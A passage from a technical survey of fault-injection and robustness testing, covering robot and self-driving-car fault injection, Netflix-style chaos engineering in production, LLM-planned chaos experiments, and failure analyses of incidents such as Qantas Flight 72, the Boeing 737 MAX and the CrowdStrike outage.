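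Over five years, the team tested 17 systems, including humanoid robots, industrial arms, and unmanned aircraft and boats. They analyzed more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects, though some bug reports lacked enough detail to be classified fully.

Of the 133 bugs that could be classified by the messages needed to trigger them, 74 appeared only if the robot had also received suitable normal messages before the bad value, after it, or both. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, so a test that never put it in reverse would have missed the bug. Its software compared the speed with the limit without first removing the minus sign, and therefore treated any speed in reverse as below the limit.

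A test might also need to send normal messages after the fault. For example, a bad value can enter a filter that averages recent measurements, and the effect becomes visible only after the robot has processed several more measurements.

The bad data was usually simple. For 42% of the bugs, one wrong value in one field was enough, and another 22% involved several fields of one faulty message. Only 8% required the tester to send bad data repeatedly. But the rest of the message often had to be right, and some bugs occurred only when 10 to 14 fields met particular conditions. A program that generated messages at random would rarely produce such a combination. ASTAA changes one part of a real message and takes the other fields from normal traffic.

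About 69% of the bugs caused a crash or a hang, which are also the failures that Ballista could detect. This figure partly reflects what the testers could check, since some of the robots had no written safety rules and crashes and hangs were the main things to look for. In one system that did have such rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or a hang.

One of these robots compared its speed with a limit. The testers replaced the speed with NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is greater than another number always gives false, so the software never detected that the robot was over the limit, and the robot kept accelerating. It might have been safer for the software to crash, if that had stopped the robot.

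Hutchison and colleagues also judged which checks could have prevented the bugs. For 58 of them, checking a single value would have been enough, for example by rejecting NaN or a number outside the permitted range. Another 40 required comparing values, such as checking whether a table's stated size matches its height times its width. Only 14 would have escaped both kinds of check. This fits the earlier finding about bad data, since most of the injected values were wrong in a way that software can recognize. The result is weaker evidence about values that are false but plausible.

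The testers often left time stamps and sequence numbers unchanged, because receivers tended to reject a message with an odd time stamp immediately, ending the test. This made the search for other bugs more productive, but it produced relatively little evidence about stale, late and repeated messages.

Developers sometimes doubt that an injected value could occur in practice. In one case, ASTAA found that a robot arm would accept a negative angle of any size and could hit the robot's own base. The developers dismissed the report as implausible. They fixed the bug after triggering it by accident on the real robot a few weeks later, when the arm badly damaged an expensive tool at its end.

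The team found more than half of the bugs by testing parts of a robot separately, often with recorded data. In the complete robot, another component might filter out the bad values that trigger them. Hutchison and colleagues report, however, that they traced many of these bugs to inputs of the whole system. *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, by Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, turns this tracing into a method that starts with a bug in one software unit and works outward to check whether any external input could trigger it.

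The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that ASTAA finds more bugs than ordinary testing would. Most of the robots were prototypes, and finished products may have fewer such bugs, although the team found similar ones in mature software libraries.

### DriveFI: choosing the dangerous moment

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) found that injecting faults into a self-driving car at random times wastes most of the runs. They tested their tool, DriveFI, on two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0, entirely in simulators. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 metre of an object ahead or left its lane.

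About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. The driving systems received new sensor data several times a second, so a correct value soon replaced a wrong one. Filters smoothed out sudden jumps in the data. Also, at most moments in a drive, nothing is close enough for the vehicle to hit.

Some of the random faults flipped single bits in the graphics processors that ran DriveAV. About 1.9% of these changed the commands to the steering, throttle or brakes, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% made the driving software crash or freeze. Jha and colleagues did not count these as hazards because they expected a backup system to take over, but the experiment did not test whether one would.

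To find more dangerous faults, DriveFI calculates how much room the car has. The researchers define a safety potential,

δ = d_safe − d_stop,

where d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as δ is above zero, both along the road and sideways. A fault f is critical if δ is above zero without the fault and the predicted δ with it is zero or less.

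DriveFI searches for critical faults in four steps:

1. It simulates a drive without faults and records the state of the software in every scene, meaning every camera frame.
2. For each scene, it considers 41 possible faults, such as "throttle at maximum" or "obstacle disappears". A Bayesian network predicts the car's speed, position and direction a moment later if that one value were false. The network is a statistical model whose links follow the flow of data from the sensors to the controls. The researchers trained it on normal drives and on drives with random faults.
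3. It calculates the new stopping distance from the laws of motion and puts the fault on a list if the predicted δ is zero or less.
4. It runs each fault on the list in the simulator to see whether a hazard really follows.

In one example, the car is driving on a highway at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) when another car cuts in, and δ falls from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The extra speed uses up the remaining 2 metres, and even full braking can't prevent a crash. The car might have recovered from the same fault if δ had still been 20 metres.

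| | Random injection | Bayesian selection |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | DriveAV and Apollo | Apollo |
| Faults injected | About 5,000 | 561 |
| Hazards | 0 | 460 |
| Time | Several weeks | Under 4 hours to select the faults, about 54 hours to simulate them |

Of the 460 hazards, 95% were collisions with a pedestrian. The hazards were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. In many of these scenes, the car had just registered a pedestrian or started to brake. Others were in bends with no car ahead to follow, where a missing lane marking left Apollo without guidance. One of the three simulated drives had no other vehicle or pedestrian in the car's path, and DriveFI found no critical fault in it.

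Jha and colleagues report that their method was 3,690 times faster than simulating every possible fault. One drive has 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults, which would take 615 days to simulate at 9 minutes each, compared with 4 hours for the method to select faults. The 4 hours exclude the 54 hours of simulation that confirmed the hazards. However, the 561 faults came from three drives, and simulating every possible fault in all three would take about 1,845 days. With both corrections, the method was still about 760 times faster.

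The contrast between 460 hazards and none is less reliable. The random experiments included 2,400 bit flips in DriveAV, whereas the Bayesian selection worked on Apollo and changed the outputs of whole software modules. Given the 460 known hazards among the 295,200 possible faults in the three Apollo drives, a random sample of 5,000 faults would be expected to include about eight hazards. Guided selection would still have been far more effective, but random injection would probably have found some hazards.

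In other tests, without Bayesian selection, the researchers kept a value wrong over many consecutive scenes, and some of these runs ended in hazards. In one, they forced the throttle to its maximum for 30 scenes in a row, and Apollo could not stop in time. Bayesian selection was most useful for finding the rare moments when one wrong value in a single scene was enough to cause a hazard.

DriveFI's list contained 101 faults that turned out to be harmless. The number of dangerous faults it missed is unknown, because the researchers did not simulate the ones that the network had filtered out. DriveFI's model of motion also ignores skidding, so it could underestimate the danger on a wet road. Both driving systems date from before 2020, so the results don't show how today's self-driving cars would respond.

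### How the choice of faults affects the results

The two selection methods would give very different failure rates for the same software. Of the faults that DriveFI selected for Apollo, 82% caused a hazard, while the known hazards make up about 0.16% of all possible faults in the three drives. A reader who saw only one figure could easily misjudge how robust Apollo was.

In *On the Selection of Error Model(s) For OS Robustness Evaluation*, Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared three kinds of error at the interface between an operating system and its device drivers, the programs that control hardware such as disks. They injected flipped bits, bad values chosen by data type (as in Ballista) and random values. The kind of error affected how long the evaluation took and how precise it was, and flipped bits took the most time.

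It therefore makes sense to choose faults to suit the purpose of the test. A developer looking for weaknesses should inject faults where and when they would do the most harm. Lineage-driven fault injection, used for internet services, is a related method, and searching for the worst case also somewhat resembles red-teaming. Estimating the risk of an accident requires faults in the proportions in which they occur in normal operation. For Apollo, that would mean knowing how often the throttle command goes wrong without injection, and how often a pedestrian has just stepped into the road when it does.

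## Fault injection in running internet services

The results for Apollo depended on which situations the simulated drives contained. Internet companies can avoid this problem by injecting faults into the production system, the live service that customers are using, rather than into test copies. They call this practice chaos engineering.

Much of the method comes from Netflix. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, report that the company's engineers change the production system hundreds of times a day. It consists of hundreds of small programs, called microservices, which run on thousands of machines and call one another over the network. One remembers where each viewer stopped watching, another recommends films, and so on. Each call between them is an interface, and Netflix relies on three main defences there:

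- A timeout limits how long the caller waits for an answer.
- A retry sends the request again, often to a different server.
- A fallback replaces the missing answer with a reasonable default, such as a list of popular films instead of personal recommendations.

As with the safety mechanisms in cars, normal operation rarely triggers these defences. (A study of production failures by Yuan and colleagues traced most of the catastrophic ones to bad error handling.)

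### An experiment with a control group

Basiri and colleagues give four principles for chaos experiments: state a hypothesis about the system's steady state, inject events that could really happen, run the experiment in production, and automate it to run repeatedly as the system changes.

The steady state is a measurable output that indicates normal service. Netflix mainly uses the number of videos customers successfully start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. An online shop might count completed purchases. Basiri and colleagues want the hypothesis to be about such a measure, taken at the boundary of the whole system, because internal measures such as processor load can change without customers noticing.

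The measure is the experiment's oracle. The engineers check whether customers who get the fault can start videos about as often as customers who don't. They can't compare the result with a written requirement, as an aircraft maker can, because nobody has a complete specification of how hundreds of changing services should behave together.

Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, describe such an experiment with the bookmarks service, which remembers where viewers stopped. If it fails, viewers should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. The service that calls it, named API, runs on 180 servers in this example. The Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) then carries out the experiment:

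1. It starts two small copies of API, with two servers each.
2. It randomly assigns 1% of active users to a fault group and another 1% to a control group, and sends each group's requests to its own copy.
3. It attaches an instruction to every request from the fault group. When API tries to call the bookmarks service for one of these requests, the call returns an error.
4. It counts successful and failed video starts in both groups every second, and stops the experiment if the fault group does much worse.
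5. At the end, it removes the copies and compares the two groups statistically.

The control group gets its own new servers because comparing the users exposed to the fault with the other 98% would mix the effect of the fault with any effect of moving users to a small group of newly started servers. Iannillo and colleagues used a null injector for much the same reason.

Netflix also limits how much harm the experiments can do. They run only on weekdays between 9 and 5, when engineers are at work to respond. Experiments running at the same time may together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions. Netflix's usual monitoring data are about five minutes old, so the automatic stop uses a separate feed that is only seconds behind.

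The comparison can miss serious harm to a small share of users. If one brand of television accounts for 1 in 1,000 users and none of them can start a video, starts in the fault group fall by only about 0.1%, which is easily lost in random variation. Counting errors makes rare problems more visible, but one device that fails repeatedly can produce many errors. Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error threshold for the automatic stop substantially because of this noise.

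### From switching off machines to failing single calls

Netflix's earlier tool, Chaos Monkey, switches off randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours. It gave engineers a strong reason to build services that survive the loss of a machine, and they now do so routinely. Netflix then extended the idea to whole regions in monthly exercises called Chaos Kong. Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects customers from one region to others as if the first had failed.

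Switching off a machine affects everyone whose requests it was handling. Netflix's Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which ChAP uses, instead injects faults into individual calls and can limit them to chosen users. It can delay a call or make it return an error. These two faults can simulate the effects of many problems, because defective code often causes calls to return errors, and a shortage of memory or processing power often makes them slow.

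Injected faults don't represent every cause of failure. In one experiment, Netflix made calls to a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. The company then had an incident in which none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that callers use to find them. Netflix's fault injection tool, FIT, could inject only one type of error at each point, and the incident produced a different type.

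FIT also depends on code in shared Java libraries. New versions can take months to reach every service, and services written in other languages need their own. Heorhiadi, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2016), in *Gremlin*, avoid this by tampering with the messages themselves. They place proxies, programs that relay messages, between the services, much as a tester inserts a device into an aircraft's data link. A proxy can abort a message, delay it or modify its contents, and testers combine these actions to imitate larger problems:

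| Simulated problem | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| Overloaded service | Delays 75% of requests by 100 milliseconds and answers the other 25% with the error "service unavailable" |
| Crashed service | Cuts the connection without returning an error |
| Hung service | Holds each request for an hour |
| False success | Leaves the success code in a reply but changes the data |

The tester writes a "recipe" that specifies a problem to simulate and how the services should react, such as "retry at most five times". The proxies log the messages, and Gremlin checks the log for the expected reaction. Another common requirement is a circuit breaker, which makes a service stop calling a failing partner for a while and use a default answer instead.

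Heorhiadi and colleagues tried Gremlin on a WordPress plugin that sends searches to a separate search server. When the server returned errors or was unreachable, the plugin correctly switched to WordPress's built-in search. When the server was slow, the plugin waited, however long the delay. In another test, Gremlin aborted 100 requests in a row and then delayed the next 100 by three seconds. All the delayed requests took at least three seconds, whereas with a circuit breaker some would have returned immediately. A tester who injected only errors would have concluded that the plugin handled a failing search server well.

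One team at IBM found bugs in its error handling by writing a recipe, before running any test. Running the recipes then exposed a bug in a widely used library that was supposed to handle timeouts for developers.

FIT can't change the contents of a reply, and counting video starts would rarely reveal a wrong reply. If the bookmarks service returned the wrong position in a film, the video would still start. Netflix's experiments are therefore much better evidence about missing and slow replies than about plausible but wrong ones.

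### Generating experiments automatically

Netflix first expected each team to run its own experiments, but few did so regularly. It then built Monocle, which generates experiments for every call that one service makes to another. Each experiment makes the call fail, slows it to just within its timeout, or slows it past the timeout. Monocle prioritizes calls that many requests depend on and skips experiments that are likely to harm customers, such as failing a call that has no fallback.

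A slow call can cause problems even if it eventually succeeds. In one experiment, Netflix added about 900 milliseconds to a call. Each waiting call occupies a thread, which can handle only one call at a time. Netflix's software provides ten threads by default, so if each call takes 0.9 seconds, they can handle at most about 11 calls a second. In the experiment, all the threads were busy, so the software rejected further calls and gave customers the fallback. The engineers fixed the problem by shortening the timeout, which had been far longer than the call normally needed.

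Collecting the settings in one place exposed some faults without any experiment. For example, one part of a program might time out a call after 1 second while another part allowed retries for up to 4 seconds.

Monocle leaves out calls it has already marked unsafe, so its experiments mostly test whether existing timeouts and fallbacks work. The share of these experiments that reveal a problem would therefore be a poor estimate of how fragile the whole system is. Despite the automation, Netflix's engineers checked each apparent weakness by hand before reporting it, because false alarms would have lost them the other teams' trust.

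Testing one call at a time can miss failures that need two faults. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a scenario in which service A calls B, and B calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors. B's fallback is broken, so B returns errors to A. A's own fallback is to call C directly, which makes the overload worse. An experiment that injects faults into 0.15% of traffic, as in the paper's example, could show that A calls C directly, but it would add too little load to reproduce the outage.

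### Working backwards from a success

Three services have seven possible combinations of one or more failures, and 100 services have about 10³⁰. Lineage-driven fault injection, which Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced in 2015, reduces the number to test by starting with a successful request and determining what made it succeed. If a system has several ways to produce the result, only a combination of faults that blocks all of them can cause a failure.

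Suppose a home page needs a list of films. It normally gets a ready-made list from a cache. If the cache fails, a list builder makes a new list with data from a history service, but the tester doesn't know this yet.

1. The tester traces a successful request and sees that the cache supplied the list. The only known path is the cache, so the first fault to try is a failure of the cache.
2. The tester injects that fault. The page still loads, and the new trace shows that the builder and the history service produced the list together. There are now two known paths.
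3. To block both paths, the cache has to fail together with either the builder or the history service. In logical notation, the condition is cache ∧ (builder ∨ history).
4. The tester makes the cache and the builder fail. The page does not load, so the tester has found a failure.
5. The tester makes the cache and the history service fail. The page loads, because the builder uses popular films when it has no history. This reveals a third path, the builder alone. Blocking all three paths requires the cache and the builder to fail, and the tester has already tried that combination.

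The search ends after three experiments. The tester doesn't need to fail the builder, the history service or both while the cache is working, because the cache can supply the list without them. Failing all three services would also reveal nothing new, since the page already fails without the cache and the builder.

This reasoning depends on complete traces. If the cache sometimes needed the history service and the trace did not record that dependency, the method would wrongly classify a failure of the history service as harmless.

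The original prototype simulated programs written in a special research language, so it could repeat the same run with different faults. In *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to Netflix, where software and data change constantly and nobody can repeat a customer's request exactly. They treated requests that use the same set of services as repeats of one another. When a request arrived, a statistical model predicted that set from details such as the web address and device type.

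Some services returned a success code even when the customer saw an error, so the researchers used reports from customers' devices to judge whether requests had succeeded. They recorded a failure only if more than 75% of the requests with a given combination of faults went wrong. They also treated missing reports as failures, because some faults disabled the reporting as well.

The trial at Netflix focused on "App Boot", the request that starts the app and loads the first list of films. Alvaro and Andrus's talk slides, *monkeys in lab coats ii*, put the number of services at about 100. The search took just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could prevent customers from watching. Several of these failures required a combination of faults.

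The comparison with 10³⁰ combinations slightly overstates the method's advantage, because nobody would test them all. Testing each of 100 services alone and then every pair would take 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 experiments, still about 25 times as many as the researchers needed. They did not run random injection on App Boot for comparison, so the trial doesn't show how many of the 11 failures a simpler search would have found.

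### When to test in production

Netflix can't build a full copy of its system for tests. Basiri and colleagues argue that even companies that can build one should experiment in production, because simulated customers behave differently from real ones and the copy's settings differ from those in production. Alvaro and colleagues add that engineers can tell only in production whether real customers got what they wanted.

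Zhang, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*, describe the constraints and risks of injecting faults in production. The injector must not slow the system much, and privacy and security rules limit what engineers can observe. An experiment that goes wrong can corrupt data, degrade the service and lose money. Restricting the faults to artificial test requests reduces the risk, but Heorhiadi and colleagues point out that such a request can still crash a service that real customers are using, or leave behind data that the injector cannot clear.

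Whether to inject faults in production depends largely on whether people can undo the damage. A viewer who can't start a video can try again a few minutes later, but a duplicate payment or a deleted record may cause lasting trouble. Testing outside production is usually preferable for services whose failures could cause such trouble, for faults that engineers can't confine to a few users, and for the first run of a new experiment. It is also reasonable when the system is small enough to copy faithfully. A service's industry doesn't by itself determine where to test, since Basiri and colleagues mention similar experiments on a live financial trading system.

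Teams that test in production can avoid exposing customers to unrealistic faults. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) presents Phoebe, a tool that records which errors a program already gets from its operating system and then injects the same errors more often. For example, it might raise the rate of a one-in-a-million error to 1%. If the natural rate fluctuates, Phoebe uses the highest rate it has recorded. The injected errors are realistic, but the method does not test errors that have not occurred yet.

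### Recent practice, including AI agents

Counting successful requests can fail to reveal that a service is doing something harmful. Google's *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a set of slides by the engineer Yury Niño, suggests instead deriving experiments from a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It starts with the losses that people want to prevent. Engineers then draw a diagram of which component controls which, and look for commands that could cause a loss, for instance by coming too late.

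The slides apply this to a conversational agent that carries out transactions with a bank. If the connection to the bank is slow, the software between the user and the agent may time out while the agent still tries to complete a transaction. The proposed experiment delays calls to the bank by 5 seconds while many users make requests at once. It fails if a user sees a timeout and the bank has not processed the transaction. A timeout seems more dangerous if the bank has made the payment, because the user may pay again. A good oracle would compare the message shown to the user with the bank's records in both cases.

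Niño recommends running these experiments before the system goes into production. The slides illustrate how to choose faults but give no measurements to show that choosing them this way finds more problems.

Language models can also plan chaos experiments. *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and Tajri, 2025) presents ChaosEater, which uses them to test systems that run on Kubernetes, a program that starts, restarts and connects an application's parts. The models define the steady state, invent a scenario such as a Black Friday rush of visitors, and choose the faults to inject. They write the checks as short scripts, so ordinary code determines whether a run passes. If the run fails, the models change the system's configuration and repeat the experiment.

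The researchers planted one weakness in each of two test systems. A small web server was set never to restart after a crash, and an online shop with 29 configuration files had only one copy of its front end. ChaosEater completed all five runs on each system, fixing the web server every time and the shop four times. A run cost $0.21 and took 11 minutes for the web server, compared with $0.84 and 25 minutes for the shop.

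In the remaining run, the system passed the checks that the models had written, so they changed nothing and the planted weakness stayed. When the same models write the test and the repair, an easy test can hide a problem. A prompt in *ChaosEater* (2025), the extended version of the paper, makes this more likely because it calls for steady states that each concern a single Kubernetes resource. The right number of front-end copies may be running while customers still see errors, which is why Netflix measures at the boundary of the whole system. Both planted weaknesses were also visible in the configuration files, so the study gives little evidence about faults that only an experiment would reveal. Kikuta and colleagues limit ChaosEater to development environments for security reasons.

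Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a fault-injection service, now recommends fault-injection tests for systems built on AI agents. Its *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises companies to run the tests at least once a month outside production and to block the release of new software that fails them. For each fault, the team should write down in advance which fallback should start, how much loss of capability is acceptable and how quickly the system should recover. Every three months, operations staff should also practise responding to deliberate failures in a production-like environment.

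AWS's examples of faults are failed machines, broken network connections and limits on the number of requests. A team that tested only these would not learn how an agent handles tool results that are plausible but wrong or stale. Recent experiments with agents have included such results.

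## What incident reports and audits of deployed systems show

Fault injection experiments cover only the faults someone thought of. Incident reports describe faults that reached users anyway, and the best ones contain enough detail to identify the input that earlier tests omitted.

### Qantas Flight 72: a gap of 1.2 seconds

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its flight control computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the command to false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The computers lower the nose if this angle becomes too large.

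Three units supplied readings of the angle. Unit 1 began to send spikes, brief false values that it marked as valid. It probably produced them by combining the value of one measurement with the label of another. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and compared all three units to detect a false reading. If unit 1 or 2 differed strongly from the others, the computers did the following:

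1. They kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. They then accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 as valid.

On Flight 72, another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended. Unit 1 gave an angle of 50.6°, and the average with unit 2 was 26°. The computers responded with a strong nose-down command.

The untested input was a pair of spikes, with the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began. A tester who injected a single spike, a sudden jump or a steadily drifting value would have seen the filter work. Even repeated spikes usually did no harm. The same unit had sent them for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path.

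Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule late in development. During a test flight in December 1991, two sensors were temporarily wrong in the same way, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the filter, tested it on that situation and repeated its older tests. It told the ATSB that it had also considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that the filter could handle them. But the supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail did not include repeated spikes, and neither company had seen them before.

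The ATSB thinks that tests would not realistically have included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless somebody already suspected a problem. A systematic review of the filter would probably have found the problem, but engineers would have had to check every type of input in each of the filter's modes, and especially as it switched between modes. An injector can do something similar by varying the gap between two spikes in small steps.

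The accident was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The certification guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million for a failure of this severity, so the accident doesn't show that the aircraft fell short of its safety standard.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an effect without its cause

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right one on the first flight and 59° higher on the second. The aircraft had a function, MCAS, that could act on a high reading from just one sensor. It repeatedly moved the stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

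*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in 2019, describes how Boeing tested unwanted MCAS movements in a flight simulator before the aircraft entered service. The testers moved the simulated stabilizer directly, as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, rather than giving MCAS a false sensor reading. Boeing told the board that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

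But other systems also used the sensor readings, so a false reading had effects that the simulator test left out.

| What the pilots noticed | Simulator test | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| The trim wheel turned and the nose moved down | Yes | Yes |
| The control column became heavier | Yes | Yes |
| The column shook, which warns of a stall | No | Yes |
| Alerts appeared because the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes | No | Yes |

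Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement and follow a memorized procedure, which includes switching off the motor that moves it. Neither accident crew responded as assumed, and neither did the crew who had flown the first aircraft on its previous flight with the same sensor fault. That earlier crew switched off the motor and landed safely, but only after several nose-down movements. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots, and recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that could accompany such a failure.

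A tester should therefore inject a fault before the point where the signal branches. Injecting it later is adequate only if everything that matters passes through that one interface. For example, the earlier test of a car's brakes deleted a pedestrian from the camera software's list of objects. This imitates low sun reasonably well if only the braking software matters. If the sun also hides the lane markings, the test misses that effect, and the tester should alter the camera image instead.

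Boeing's kind of test is still useful, because a faulty motor could also move the stabilizer without setting off the other alerts. But Boeing needed a second test with a false sensor reading.

### Four software outages

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Techzine's *One expected input field too many was reason for Crowdstrike BSOD*. CrowdStrike regularly sends its customers files with new rules for recognizing attacks, and a program on each computer compares these rules with the computer's activity. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

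The mismatch went unnoticed for months because the test files and the first files sent to customers had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The new file had a specific criterion in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, accessed memory it should not have, and crashed the whole computer.

The untested input was a legitimate rule. CrowdStrike's checking software approved the file because, like the file, it expected 21 values. The company already used fault injection and fuzzing, but it ran those tests when it released a new version of the program, with the rule files that existed then. In aircraft software, DO-178C guards against this by requiring coverage of every permitted value in a configuration file.

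Afterwards, CrowdStrike added automated tests that put a specific criterion in every field. It also made the program check the number of values before reading them, and it now sends each new file to a few computers before the rest.

Google Cloud had a similar outage on 12 June 2025. Google had added code to its program for checking whether customers are within their usage limits. It introduced the code region by region as a precaution, but the new part would run only after a certain change to the policy data. When Google made that change, the data contained blank fields that the new code could not handle, and the program crashed and restarted repeatedly. The data had spread around the world within seconds, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that Google also said it would have caught the fault before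 release if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a switch for turning on a feature gradually.

An oversized input file caused the outage of 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites. According to the company's report, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognize bots. The software accepted at most 200 entries but normally needed about 60, so nobody had run into the limit before. When the file exceeded it, the software crashed and many websites became unreachable.

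All three companies had produced the bad input themselves, and their software treated it as trusted. Cloudflare has since promised to check its own files as strictly as files from customers. Netflix's experiments probably would not have found these faults, because the experiments do not change the contents of replies.

According to Amazon, a timing error caused the AWS outage of October 2025. Several copies of a program update the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Each copy takes a plan, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and applies it. One copy was unusually slow, and another installed a newer plan before the slow copy had applied its own. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses in the affected region.

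The slow copy had made the right check, but the result was stale by the time the copy acted on it. To find this fault, a tester would have to pause one copy between the check and the update, let another copy overtake it, and then run the clean-up. Delaying a network call at random would rarely produce that sequence.

### How obvious were the missing tests?

A missing test looks obvious after an investigator has identified it. The ATSB lists several simple additions that would have prevented the spikes' effect or reduced it, such as a limit on how fast the angle may change. It notes that engineers include such features when they see a need for them, and that every addition can introduce new faults. Airbus told the ATSB that nobody can test all combinations of inputs to such a complex system.

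Hindsight distorts some of these cases more than others. A tester could have reached the three bad data files by following general rules, without suspecting any particular fault:

- Put a specific value in each field in turn. For CrowdStrike's rules, this would have taken 21 tests.
- Leave each field blank in turn, which would have covered Google's policy data.
- Exceed every limit by one, which would have covered Cloudflare's file.

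Ballista's developers were already using lists of exceptional input values in 1998. The failures on Flight 72 and at AWS are harder to anticipate because each required two events in a particular order, separated by a particular delay. To find such failures, a tester would have to vary the timing around every check in the system, which takes far more runs than trying a list of values.

Incident reports also lack a comparison group. They don't include counts of the dangerous inputs that the same companies had caught in testing, or of the untested inputs that never caused trouble. Another weakness is that most of the software reports were written by the company responsible for the outage. The two aircraft reports come from government investigators.

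### Which faults people report

Large collections of failure reports give some idea of which faults are common, which a handful of famous incidents can't. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Ding Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five distributed systems, including the database Cassandra. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

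In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software received an explicit signal of a non-fatal error and then handled it badly. Some of the mistakes were trivial, such as error handlers that were empty or contained only a programmer's note to write the code later. Yuan and colleagues estimated that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed 58% of the catastrophic failures. This is a strong argument for injecting explicit errors, even though they seem less interesting than subtle ones.

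Explicit errors also dominate the reports about tools for language-model agents. To choose realistic faults for MCP-Injector, Iannillo and colleagues collected GitHub issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed code changes) from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. A language model classified 57,240 of these threads, about three quarters of which did not describe a failure. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 threads by hand and reported high agreement.

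After the researchers set aside unclear cases, 13,824 failures remained. Their counts give the following shares.

| What the agent's side received | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 71.2% |
| Wrong content in a valid format | 15.1% |
| Content that violates the format | 4.0% |
| No reply | 8.2% |
| A late reply | 1.5% |

Iannillo and colleagues classify both kinds of bad content as silent content failures, which make up 19.1% in total. About a fifth of these violate the expected format, so an ordinary format check could catch them. The two timing faults make up 9.7%.

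The faults were split even less evenly by persistence, with about 91.3% permanent, 8.0% intermittent and only 0.75% transient. Transient faults are probably underreported, because few people will write a bug report if a request fails once and succeeds on the second attempt. A permanent fault keeps annoying users until somebody reports it. Wrong content is probably underreported too, because a user has to notice that it is wrong.

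Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub reports contain too many persistent, reproducible failures. They point to a study of software faults from 18 space missions, in which 61.4% of the 520 faults were also reproducible. Still, they call their mix of faults a stress profile and don't claim that it matches the rates at which tools fail in use. An agent tested with this mix would get almost no benefit from retrying, though its retries might be quite valuable in ordinary use.

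The kinds of failure reported also depend on who writes the report. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub. The research papers concentrated on failures of planning, reasoning and knowledge. On GitHub, most failures occurred while the agent was carrying out its plan, often involving a problem with a tool, an interface to outside software or the underlying infrastructure.

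The two groups may see different failures because researchers studying an agent's reasoning find mistakes in that reasoning, while developers report the errors that stopped their programs. Li and colleagues therefore warn that the contrast need not reflect how common the failures are. The GitHub failures are also not fully independent, because they come from only 467 issues and pull requests, most of which contained more than one failure.

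Li and colleagues' classification separates failures that look alike from outside. When an agent repeatedly calls a tool without success, they attribute the failure to the agent if it is ignoring an error message that explains what to change, and to the tool if the request is valid but the tool's interface has changed. An injection experiment can change the interface on purpose, and testers can then check the record of the agent's calls to see whether it also ignores error messages that explain what to change.

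### Looking for failures that nobody reported

Researchers can avoid some of this reporting bias by searching for silent failures themselves. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, searched ToolUniverse, which connects language-model agents to scientific databases and other research tools. They counted a failure as silent if the call seemed to succeed, the information it returned was not good enough for the task, and nothing adequately warned the agent or the user. For example, a database might return the first 1,000 of 10,000 matching records, and the agent might present them as all the records.

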